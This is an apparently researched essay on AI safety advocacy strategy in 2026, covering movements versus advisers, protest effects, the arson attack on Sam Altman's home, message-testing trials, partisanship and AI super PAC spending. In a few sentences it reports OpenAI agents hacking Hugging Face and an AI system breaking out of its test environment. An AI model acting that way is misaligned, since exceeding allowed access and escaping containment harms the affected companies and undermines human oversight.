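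Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, describes how groups in the climate movement disagree about policy and tactics but share the goal of slowing and reversing global warming. An AI movement could similarly demand independent checks of powerful systems before release and leave the thresholds to experts. Leicht replies that a vague demand lets politicians pass a weak law and claim credit. That is a real danger, though the experts who advise on the law can say publicly when it is too weak.

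Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him to have AI vetted before release. Their demand was simple and would still make sense for a new generation of models, which is evidence against Leicht's view. The San Francisco protest is better evidence for it. One of the protesters' demands was that each company's chief executive commit to pausing if all the others did, which is sensible but hard to express in a slogan.

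Leicht uses road safety to explain why visible progress matters to a movement. Campaigners could see deaths fall and move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their members. No comparable figure exists for the risk of an AI catastrophe, and some apparent victories may be harmful, such as a company's decision to keep its most powerful model for internal use. Advisers can't measure the risk either, but they are usually paid to continue, while volunteers may leave if nothing seems to change. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains AI risk to the general public, thinks the main task is to persuade people that they can make a difference. A movement can show its members a law it helped to pass, but its leaders would be wrong to treat the law as proof that the risk has fallen.

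The disagreement about other causes taking over the movement is deeper. Leicht expects anger about jobs, the environment and large companies to push extinction risk aside, especially before the 2028 presidential election. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, thinks these worries and the fear of losing control of AI all come from powerful executives whom nobody holds to account. He also expects Congress to legislate on AI whether or not safety advocates take part, so those who stay away will have no influence on the result. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, so a campaign about extinction alone would probably stay small.

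The 2026 elections support Leicht's view of what moves voters, since successful candidates campaigned on data centres and technology billionaires. They don't show that anyone captured a safety movement, because opposition to data centres grew mostly without one. Safety advocates can't prevent that larger movement by staying out, and they have to decide whether to work with it. The risk in joining is that a county's ban on a data centre may only move it elsewhere, without changing how safely anyone trains a model.

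### Does sponsored support still count?

Leicht's argument about artificial support depends on how politicians interpret public pressure. Supporters of a movement have told him that a vote is a vote, no matter who organised it. He answers that a senator cares less about 5,000 activists than about the larger public mood they seem to represent, and that activists recruited by a foundation are poor evidence of that mood.

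Suppose, for example, that a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that many voters in her state are angry about an AI bill, and her office then receives 500 calls. If that many calls would come 60% of the time when many voters are angry and 5% of the time when they aren't, her estimate should rise to about 84%. But if a funded group can generate calls, so that 500 would come 80% of the time when many voters are angry and 50% of the time when they aren't, her estimate should rise only to about 41%.

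Opponents do make this accusation. The investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed communication about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for by "dark money", and PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Leicht predicted that the suspicion would spread to all public support, but so far it doesn't seem to have. Professional advocates worked openly against the ban in the defence bill, and the ban still failed. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a non-profit that argues for caution on AI, signed the May 2026 letter to Trump. Politicians also have evidence that is harder to fake than phone calls, such as opinion polls and election results.

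Leicht would prefer several narrow organisations, each speaking for a particular group on a subject it knows. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by working on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. The Senate vote supports this, since the alliance that defeated the moratorium consisted mainly of such groups. The vote is weaker evidence for his warning about movements, because nobody had yet tried the kind he feared.

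People who want a broader movement can also point to SB 1047, whose supporters made many concessions and still lost. If moderation doesn't prevent opposition, they argue, advocates should build enough public support to overcome it. They underrate what moderation later gained in SB 53, but advisers alone may not be able to win back SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases.

### Pressure from inside the companies

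In July 2026, AI company employees took a third route by signing "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter on the pace of AI development. Like advisers, they know the technology, and critics can't easily dismiss them as ignorant or hostile to it. They also act in public and in numbers, as protesters do. And their employers need them, because experienced AI researchers are expensive to replace.

A signature is still a mild form of pressure. The employees asked the government to act but didn't threaten to stop work, so a company could let them sign and carry on as before. They also benefit from the industry's success, which makes their warning more credible but may limit how far they will go. If the most worried employees resign, they can speak more freely but lose their influence over what the company does.

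Some people doubt that concern inside the industry does much good. In a survey quoted by Transformer, Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, imagined that people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Most observers would think something had gone wrong. The employees' letter is a slightly better response to this doubt than private persuasion, because the signatories ask for rules that would bind their own employers. Advocates outside the companies can help by pressing for whistleblower protection and quoting the employees accurately. If advocates present the signatories as supporters of a full pause, fewer people will sign the next letter.

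### How radicals affect moderates

The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's extreme wing does to its moderate wing. Radicals can help by drawing attention to an issue and making the moderates look reasonable. They can do harm if the public doesn't distinguish between the two wings and blames the moderates for what the radicals did.

Research on other movements has found that radical tactics can reduce support for the movement that uses them but increase support for a separate, moderate group. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which people read about protests for causes such as animal rights. Participants gave less support to movements whose members blocked roads or damaged property. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online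 experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change. They kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied the radical one. Participants supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics. Radical aims alone didn't have this effect.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect outside the laboratory when they surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, London's orbital motorway. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The survey had no control group, so other news that week may have contributed to this small rise. Rogers describes a related case, Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but drew much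 more attention to home insulation. The group considered its campaign a failure, but moderate organisations working on insulation made progress.

Violence seems to have much worse effects than disruption. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6–2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5–7.9%, which he estimated using rainfall because it kept people indoors for reasons unrelated to politics.

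None of these studies covered AI, and the moderates' advantage depends on the public being able to tell the groups apart. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates in other movements but doubts that the public will separate the two in AI safety, because the same donors may fund both. The groups' names are also similar, so someone who hears about an arrest at a Stop AI protest could easily attribute it to PauseAI, which bans illegal protest. Researchers could cheaply test how disruptive protest affects support for moderate proposals by showing people a report of a disruptive AI protest and then asking what they think of a moderate safety bill.

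### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a gate. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, a 20-year-old man from Texas hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested him there and found a document that discussed humanity's "impending extinction" and contained threats against Altman.

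Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and other offences, and he pleaded not guilty in May. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that his lawyer attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and that the judge agreed to have him evaluated.

Safety groups condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home*, 2026). According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), the accused man had belonged to its public online forum for about two years and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. Stop AI said he had asked on its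 forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after moderators told him it would.

Opponents used the attack against the wider movement within days. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, who wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite". NonZero Newsletter reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also linked the attack to the movement's ideas. Critics of this argument pointed out that AI executives had used the same language. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

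It would be wrong to hold peaceful campaigners responsible for a crime they had no part in and had told their members not to commit, but people disagree about whether their warnings make such crimes more likely. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both groups, thinks that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI replies that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to restrain them. Transformer adds that decades of grave warnings about the climate haven't produced the violence one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people.

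One case can't settle this. If the allegations are true, access to two peaceful groups didn't stop the accused man, but nobody can count the people such groups have calmed. Hostility to AI also has other sources. Days before the attack, somebody fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Princeton researchers had counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centres in a year.

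Leicht was therefore right that opponents would use extremists to attack the whole movement. The lasting damage is less obvious, because the letter from Trump's allies followed about five weeks later and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act followed in July. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how officials had also moved from dismissing safety concerns to something like a mild panic, as the National Security Agency used a new AI model to look for flaws in Microsoft's software. AI's capabilities did more to cause that change than advisers or protesters did, and the change may have hidden some of the harm from the attack. Another attack, or one that killed somebody, could have a much larger effect.

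### When to use each route

Private advice suits decisions that depend on details and that few voters will notice, such as how to define a critical safety incident. It works best when an official has asked for help and following the advice requires little money or political risk. Advisers should expect less when the official already understands the problem but is under pressure from industry to ignore it. Another briefing won't counter that pressure, but pressure from voters might.

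Public pressure suits demands that people can understand in a sentence, and it has worked best for stopping a bad proposal before a fixed deadline. It needs groups that have their own members and would care about the result even without AI safety donors. An advocate who can't name any such group should find out why before paying for a campaign. Employees are most useful when the important facts are known inside a company, for instance if it is relaxing a safety rule it still advertises.

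A movement is damaging the advisers' work if officials start meetings by asking about the protesters, or if a legislator gives a protest as the reason for abandoning a bill. Advising can also damage the movement. Volunteers will leave if they learn that advisers traded away the provision they campaigned for, and advisers who want to keep their access may stop criticising companies that deserve it. Having separate staff and leadership reduces both problems. So does disclosing shared funding, because a hidden connection will look worse when a journalist finds it.

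When someone on one side does something unacceptable, the others need to respond quickly. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, hired Sherman to lead its public engagement. Clips then surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down. The center parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, but it would have been better to review the podcast before hiring him.

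## Choosing messages and avoiding a partisan split

Advisers and campaigners have to decide whether to lead with extinction, with harms that people already see (such as job losses and fraud), or with both. The choice affects who joins them and what those people expect a law to do. It can also make one political party treat AI safety as the other party's cause.

Each camp thinks the other's message does damage. People who work on present harms worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. According to an essay in Undark, AI companies give up far less by warning about a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm their products already do. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *Expert Comment* that while companies issue such warnings, the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth.

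People who worry mainly about catastrophe fear the opposite, that voters will get laws on biased software or electricity bills while the most powerful systems carry on as before. A writer from Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, gives them some support in Waging Nonviolence (2025), noting that protests over particular harms, such as a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition, have stayed scattered and local and haven't grown into a movement about AI's larger risks.

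### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the first worry with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present threats, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. If talk of extinction distracts people, the first group should have become less concerned about present harms.

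In the study, catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but they remained much more worried about problems such as biased decisions and job losses. Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's account of the study that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues more broadly that people who start worrying about one danger from AI generally don't stop worrying about another.

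Experiments that use a few headlines can't show what years of news coverage would do. They also measured what individuals worry about, and a person can take on a new worry without giving up an old one. But a legislature has limited time for debate, and a foundation that spends more on one danger has less for the others. The result is good evidence about the public but much weaker evidence about lawmakers and funders. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't set out to test the opposite worry, that present harms crowd out catastrophic ones.

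### Which messages lead people to act

Someone can be worried about AI and do nothing about it. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab planned to study this gap by showing people different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and extinction, and then measuring both what they intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

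In the March 2026 trial, researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to messages. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, reports how the harms scored on an index of willingness to act.

| Harm from AI | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
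| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That figure covers everyone, so it doesn't show which message led people to sign.

The index also shows the order of the messages more clearly than the size of the differences between them, and the essay doesn't report the underlying effects. If the scores are proportional to each message's effect on signing, the environmental message might have raised signing by 20 percentage points and the extinction message by 2.8, or they might have raised it by 5 points and 0.7. Both pairs would give scores of 100 and 14, but the larger difference would matter much more to a campaign with a small budget.

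Social Change Lab warned in its proposal that messages may work in an experiment but fail in a real campaign. The result may also be out of date, because the trial came four months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and six months before a series of public warnings from AI company staff. Either could have made catastrophe seem less remote.

In an earlier test on 1,063 people, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also found that messages about extinction worked least well, while those about jobs and children worked best. The researchers work for advocacy organisations, so they had a practical interest in learning which messages work, but no obvious reason to prefer this result. They suggest that extinction messages do poorly because people avoid thinking about their own death, find exponential change hard to imagine, and see no role for themselves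 in a story where everybody dies.

A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe AI could cause human extinction. One reader of the entrepreneur's essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, refused to join any movement concerned only with extinction, believing that the arguments were wrong and helped AI companies with their marketing. Gentler wording might help campaigners reach someone who finds the subject too frightening, but they need better evidence to persuade a sceptic.

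The essay also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people to London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. This comparison is unfair to PauseAI, since signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest can take a day. But the petition also asked for something that local officials had the power to do, and campaigners can copy that.

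Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. But people already inclined to act may have been angrier to begin with, so this doesn't prove that making people angry will make them act. Neuroscience News describes a study of 1.2 million posts on X that linked to nearly 25,000 petitions. Posts expressing moral outrage spread further but didn't necessarily bring more signatures.

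Campaigners should test their messages rather than rely on asking people what would persuade them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports that people said they would respond best to gentle, polite climate messages, but that urgent instructions with pictures of local flooding worked better when researchers tested messages on 350,000 people. An AI campaign might get a different result, but it could run the same kind of test cheaply by sending two versions of an email and counting how many people contact their representative after receiving each one.

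### Combining present and future harms

Most campaigns can mention both current and future harms, and the order may matter. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all four groups. The sequence started with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophes.

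The attack connects the two halves of the argument. A listener who has just heard about electricity bills may find extinction an abrupt change of subject, but a later loss of control is easier to imagine once an AI system has already broken out of its test environment. Focus groups are small, though, and how people turn a dial may not predict whether they will vote or write a letter. Engagious' result is a good reason to try the sequence in a larger trial.

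Stone's *UK AI Compass Report* found that the best messages in British tests named someone responsible, a consequence and a remedy. "AI could destroy everything" names only a consequence. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly advises researchers and campaigners to move away from stories in which harm is inevitable and to explain how people could design AI differently.

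In November 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, launched a campaign that shows how an extinction message can fall short. On LessWrong, *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) criticizes the campaign's video for not defining superintelligence or explaining why it would lead to extinction. Viewers already agree that extinction would be bad, so they learn nothing new from the emotional appeal. Another commenter thought the video was fine, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone. The institute could settle the disagreement by asking viewers to explain the danger after watching.

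A warning about extinction can still work with a small audience that has time to hear the argument. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, used it to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. A good opening for a meeting with a legislator may therefore work poorly on a poster.

The message also has to match the law the campaign wants. If a campaign recruits people by talking about job losses and then demands incident reports from AI developers, it is asking them to support a law that won't save their jobs. A message about an AI system that attacked another company leads naturally to a demand for incident reports.

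### What opinion polls measure

Campaigners often quote polls to show that the public is on their side. But most polls about AI risk measure only whether people are worried, and the wording of the question has a large effect on the answer. People can worry about a danger without caring about it more than other issues or acting on it.

In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% said it was somewhat or very likely. Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) describes a survey that instead asked people to name, without a list to choose from, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. Only 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

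The two surveys took place in different countries and years, so wording doesn't explain the whole difference. But the first question suggested to people that AI might destroy humanity, while the second showed how few thought of it themselves. The second is more useful to a campaigner who needs to know whether voters will raise the subject with their representative.

Believing that AI could cause extinction is also different from worrying about it. According to *Effective AI Outreach*, 22% of Americans in a 2023 poll thought extinction from AI was moderately likely within 50 years, yet 72% worried little about it. In the 2025 YouGov survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can fear a technology's future and still use it today, which makes a boycott unlikely.

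Newer British polling suggests that warnings about AI can change what people do, or at least what they say they do. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports on an Opinium survey from September 2026, the month when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Almost one in four adults said such warnings had led them to use AI less or stop using it. Opinium asked soon after the warnings, and people may have gone back to their old habits since.

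The same poll found that 69% wanted more regulation and 6% wanted less. On the most powerful systems, 37% wanted a pause until stronger safeguards were in place and 18% wanted development to stop altogether. If respondents could choose only one answer, 55% wanted at least a pause. A campaign for a permanent ban could honestly claim the support of only 18%.

Survey questions are more useful when they mention a trade-off. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which two-thirds of people wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. But people who don't want faster development give up little by agreeing to that. A harder question would ask whether respondents would accept a delay to a cancer treatment or give up a service they use.

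People don't always act on the most common worry. In the King's College survey, six in ten expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, but in Social Change Lab's trial, job losses scored well below environmental damage. Worry about jobs may be widespread because losing one is easy to imagine, while environmental damage may prompt more action because people can attend a meeting about a planned data centre.

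### How an issue becomes partisan

Few voters have time to study a bill on incident reporting, so many rely on politicians they trust. As long as leaders in both parties disagree among themselves or say little, voters' views of the bill don't divide much by party. If the two parties' leaders take opposite sides and keep repeating their positions, their supporters start to follow them. A legislator who disagrees with the party line then risks losing a primary, so fewer legislators speak up, and the parties' positions become even clearer to voters. This happened with climate policy in the United States over about two decades.

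A national poll can hide the early stages of a partisan split. Suppose 65% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support a safety bill, and the two groups are equal in size, so average support is 62.5%. A campaign then runs advertisements accusing the Republican president of working for technology billionaires. Support rises to 90% among Democrats and falls to 45% among Republicans. Average support has risen to 67.5%, but most Republican voters no longer support the bill, and their senators have a reason to vote against it.

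Campaigners should track each party separately, using exactly the same question each time. If worry rises by an average of ten points across the two parties, it may have risen by ten in both, so the issue is becoming more important, or by twenty in one and not at all in the other, so the parties are moving apart. Comparing Democrats in one survey with Republicans in another is useless because the wording affects the answers so much.

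### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

In the United States, the evidence of a partisan split is mixed. President Trump has opposed state AI laws, but Republican governors resisted him, and some of his allies want AI vetted before release. The FRONTIER Act had a sponsor from each party. In July 2026, with almost unanimous support, Illinois adopted the first state law to require annual independent audits of leading AI developers.

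Democratic leaders may be moving towards a party position on AI. *Coalition petition urges Democratic AI commission to oppose preemption*, a page by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes an effort to influence the congressional Democrats shaping the party's AI policy. A spokesman for Demand Progress, a progressive group behind the petition, mentioned jobs, children, electricity bills and AI that selects military targets, and contrasted the American people with "Big Tech executives". Since the midterm elections, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor has considered continuing without her Republican partner.

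AI isn't a partisan issue yet, mainly because Republicans disagree among themselves. Trump's position would be a much clearer signal to Republican voters if Steve Bannon and the governors shared it. A partisan split could come quickly if Democrats made AI a central part of their campaign against Trump, because Republicans who now criticise the industry would seem to be helping the Democrats.

Britain shows that anger about AI can move voters in different directions. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* reports that Labour has lost more than half the people who voted it into power, and that those leaving are the most worried about AI. Some have moved to Reform UK, on the populist right, and others to the Greens, on the left. Diffusion found that the two groups differed in their trust in the political system. Voters who had given up on it tended towards Reform, while those who thought someone could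 still repair it tended towards the Greens.

Several parties are competing for these voters, so worry about AI isn't confined to one party. But worried voters may want very different things. A Green voter might welcome a new AI regulator, whereas a Reform voter might see it as one more institution that doesn't listen. A British campaign that measured only worry would count both as supporters.

### Ways to keep both parties involved

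The most direct way to avoid a partisan split is to find messengers from both parties, but little of the evidence on messengers is relevant to this. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effect on the environment. A negative message raised support for regulation, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered it. Neither messenger represented a party, so the experiment doesn't show how a Republican would react to a Republican senator.

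Campaigners could test how a bill's sponsors affect support by showing voters the same summary with a Republican sponsor, a Democratic sponsor, one of each or none. If support from Republicans falls sharply when the only sponsor is a Democrat, it would be worth giving up something in the bill to keep a Republican sponsor. Such concessions can be large, as the FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws show.

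A second method is to choose a narrow issue that is not closely identified with either party. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have proposed a ban on AI companions for children. Britain passed the Online Safety Act partly in response to the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram. Reform UK calls the act censorship, and more than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament debated repeal and refused. The government has since extended the act to AI chatbots.

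A narrow law can survive an attack by one party if enough people in the others care about it, but it is less clear that such a law would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The entrepreneur's essay argues that testing, incident reporting and independent oversight would be useful for both child safety and the most powerful systems, though it acknowledges that this is the least proven part of the argument. A regulator that checks users' ages would have experience of demanding information from technology companies. It would still need new staff to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

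Campaigners can also set up separate organisations for conservative and progressive audiences. Each can open with a different issue, such as parents' authority over their children or the power of large companies, and a mistake by one does less damage to the other. But the two might make incompatible promises. If one tells voters that a bill will keep Washington out of their lives while the other promises a powerful new federal agency, a journalist could expose the contradiction by comparing their leaflets. The organisations should agree in advance on the facts and the bill, and vary only the reasons they emphasise.

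*Messages, frames and messengers* proposes a different organisation, a non-partisan body that would test messages and find trusted people to deliver them. The paper found that groups working on present harms and groups working on extinction risk barely talk to each other. A shared body could at least stop them from attacking each other's bills in front of the same legislator.

### When party conflict helps

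Keeping both parties happy can also lead to inaction. A party that wants to win votes on an issue has a reason to give it time in the legislature, and voters pay more attention to an issue when politicians fight about it. In a state where one party controls the legislature and the governor's office, that party can pass a law alone, so a campaign that insists on bipartisan support gives the minority party a veto it wouldn't otherwise have.

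This works less well in Congress. Most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes, and Trump could veto a bill that only Democrats supported. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. At least until the next president takes office in 2029, a federal AI law will need Trump's agreement or the support of many Republicans.

A law that one party passes alone is also easier for the other to undo. In 2022 Democrats passed a large climate spending law without any Republican votes, and three years later Republicans cut back many of its tax credits. The climate law still paid for three years of investment, so its supporters weren't wrong to pass it. An AI safety law would achieve less if it lasted only a few years, because its main benefit may not come until a dangerous system appears.

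The better strategy therefore depends on where the campaign runs. A campaign can accept a party-line vote in a state that one party securely controls, as long as its advertisements don't turn the other party's voters against AI safety in the rest of the country.

### Honesty as a limit on persuasion

Campaigners who test enough messages will eventually find one that works well but isn't quite true. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that in an experiment with 1,794 people, stories about identifiable victims raised concern more than statistics did. The most compelling story, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was also the only one that hadn't come from a news report. Campaigners can tell such a story honestly by saying at the start that it describes a possible future, and they should test whether it still works with that label.

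Forecasts need similar care. In the King's College survey, nearly six in ten Britons agreed with a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. A campaign can quote him, but if it changes "could" to "will", it will have to explain itself if fewer jobs disappear. Hubinger's 10% estimate is likewise one researcher's judgement.

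Claims about what scientists believe can be effective. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found in two experiments that telling people about a scientific consensus raised support for beneficial uses of AI. Experts don't agree on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but a campaigner can truthfully say that hundreds of AI scientists have called reducing that risk a priority. That is a weaker claim than saying experts agree on the likelihood, and it is much harder to attack.

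An invented example shows how much one false claim can cost. Suppose a legislator thinks there is an 80% chance that a campaign group checks its facts. Careful groups get 5% of their claims wrong and careless ones get 50% wrong. If she catches the group in an error, the chance that it is careful falls to

(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 29%

If the claim had been right, her confidence would have risen only from 80% to 88%. After the error, the group would need four correct claims in a row to bring her confidence back above 80%, and she may not agree to four more meetings.

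Campaigners also have to be honest about what they want. Someone who joins a group to oppose a data centre may feel cheated if they learn that its leaders care mainly about superintelligence. The leaders can start with the data centre, but their website and first meeting should state the larger aim. Some people will leave, but it is better for them to leave early than in the week before a vote.

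## Deciding whether to spend money in elections

A campaign with a sound bill and tested messages may still find that too few legislators will vote for the bill. It could then try to change who gets elected. US law bars charitable foundations from supporting or opposing candidates and most foreign citizens from funding American campaigns, so the decision is mainly one for American donors, companies and advocacy groups. Many of them spent money on elections in 2026. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites a count of $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats.

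### A method borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future, the network that opposes strict AI rules, copied the cryptocurrency industry's election strategy. In 2024 a crypto super PAC called Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races. They backed friendly candidates in both parties and spent $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic who led the Senate Banking Committee. After Brown lost, other politicians could see that the same might happen to them. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that the two networks share a strategist, Josh Vlasto, and two of their biggest donors, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

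Leading the Future has one arm for each party, and its advertisements often don't mention AI. In Texas, its Republican arm called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. In New York, its Democratic arm attacked Alex Bores, a state legislator, for having worked at Palantir, a technology company that serves the federal immigration agency. Bores said he had left because of that work and pointed out that a co-founder of Palantir was one of Leading the Future's donors.

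Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter rules. Carson said the attempt to repeat the crypto campaign left his side no choice but to take part. Some donors had the same motive. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) quotes Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who feared that politicians would stay silent if a rich and ruthless group might go after them.

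Public First also has an arm for each party, along with a non-profit, Public First Action. Scripps News reports that the non-profit raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money couldn't go towards elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. Other named donors include Anthropic researchers. The non-profit doesn't have to name its donors, which is awkward because the group's main demand is transparency. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million from unidentified donors had reached the super PACs.

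A smaller group, the Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents. The Democratic organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix lead it (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). By October it had raised $11.7 million. It mainly opposed candidates whom Leading the Future supported, including Democrats. Some in the party complained that this could help elect Republicans even less inclined to regulate AI.

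### The Alex Bores primary

Leading the Future chose Bores as its example. He had been the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in a Manhattan district so safely Democratic that the June primary would effectively decide the seat. He proposed independent safety tests for the most advanced models and a tax on AI to compensate people who lost their jobs. His main opponent, Micah Lasher, had the support of Governor Kathy Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, who was giving up the seat.

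Lasher won by about 39% to 35%. The table shows the largest sums that outside groups and donors spent.

| Source of the money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Lasher | At least $10 million |
| Public First | For Bores | About $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by a crypto executive | For Bores | $3.3 million |
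| Dream NYC, funded partly by AI workers | For Bores | $2.5 million |

Most of these figures come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Federal election filings support a figure of about $13 million for Public First's spending, though some reports, including Sataua's, put it at $15 million. Sledge found in the filings that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, of which Leading the Future spent $8.1 million. The $15 million figure may include costs that the filings don't attribute to the race.

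On either figure, AI money favoured Bores by more than two to one. But with Bloomberg's money included, each side had roughly $18–21 million, so neither had a large advantage.

People disagreed about what the result showed. Bores blamed "oligarchs" who wanted no regulation. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, thought the industry's spending was "absolutely working". Others argued that the attacks had made Bores better known. The prediction market Kalshi gave Lasher a 61% chance and Bores 10% when Leading the Future entered the race, and 68% and 31% the day before the vote, so Lasher went from about six times as likely to win as Bores to about twice as likely. Bores trailed by nine points in an independent poll in April, and the gap was four points or less in every poll in May.

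This improvement shows that the attacks didn't destroy his campaign, but it doesn't show that they helped, because other candidates were fading and his supporters were spending heavily. The simplest explanation of the result is that Lasher was the favourite throughout, with the district's political establishment behind him. The primary is also poor evidence about whether voters reject AI safety, since Lasher himself supported a national moratorium on new data centres.

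The defeat seems to have worked badly as a warning to other politicians. Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either of the big AI companies that had shown an interest in the race. In November, voters elected two other authors of state AI laws to Congress, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado.

### What happened in November

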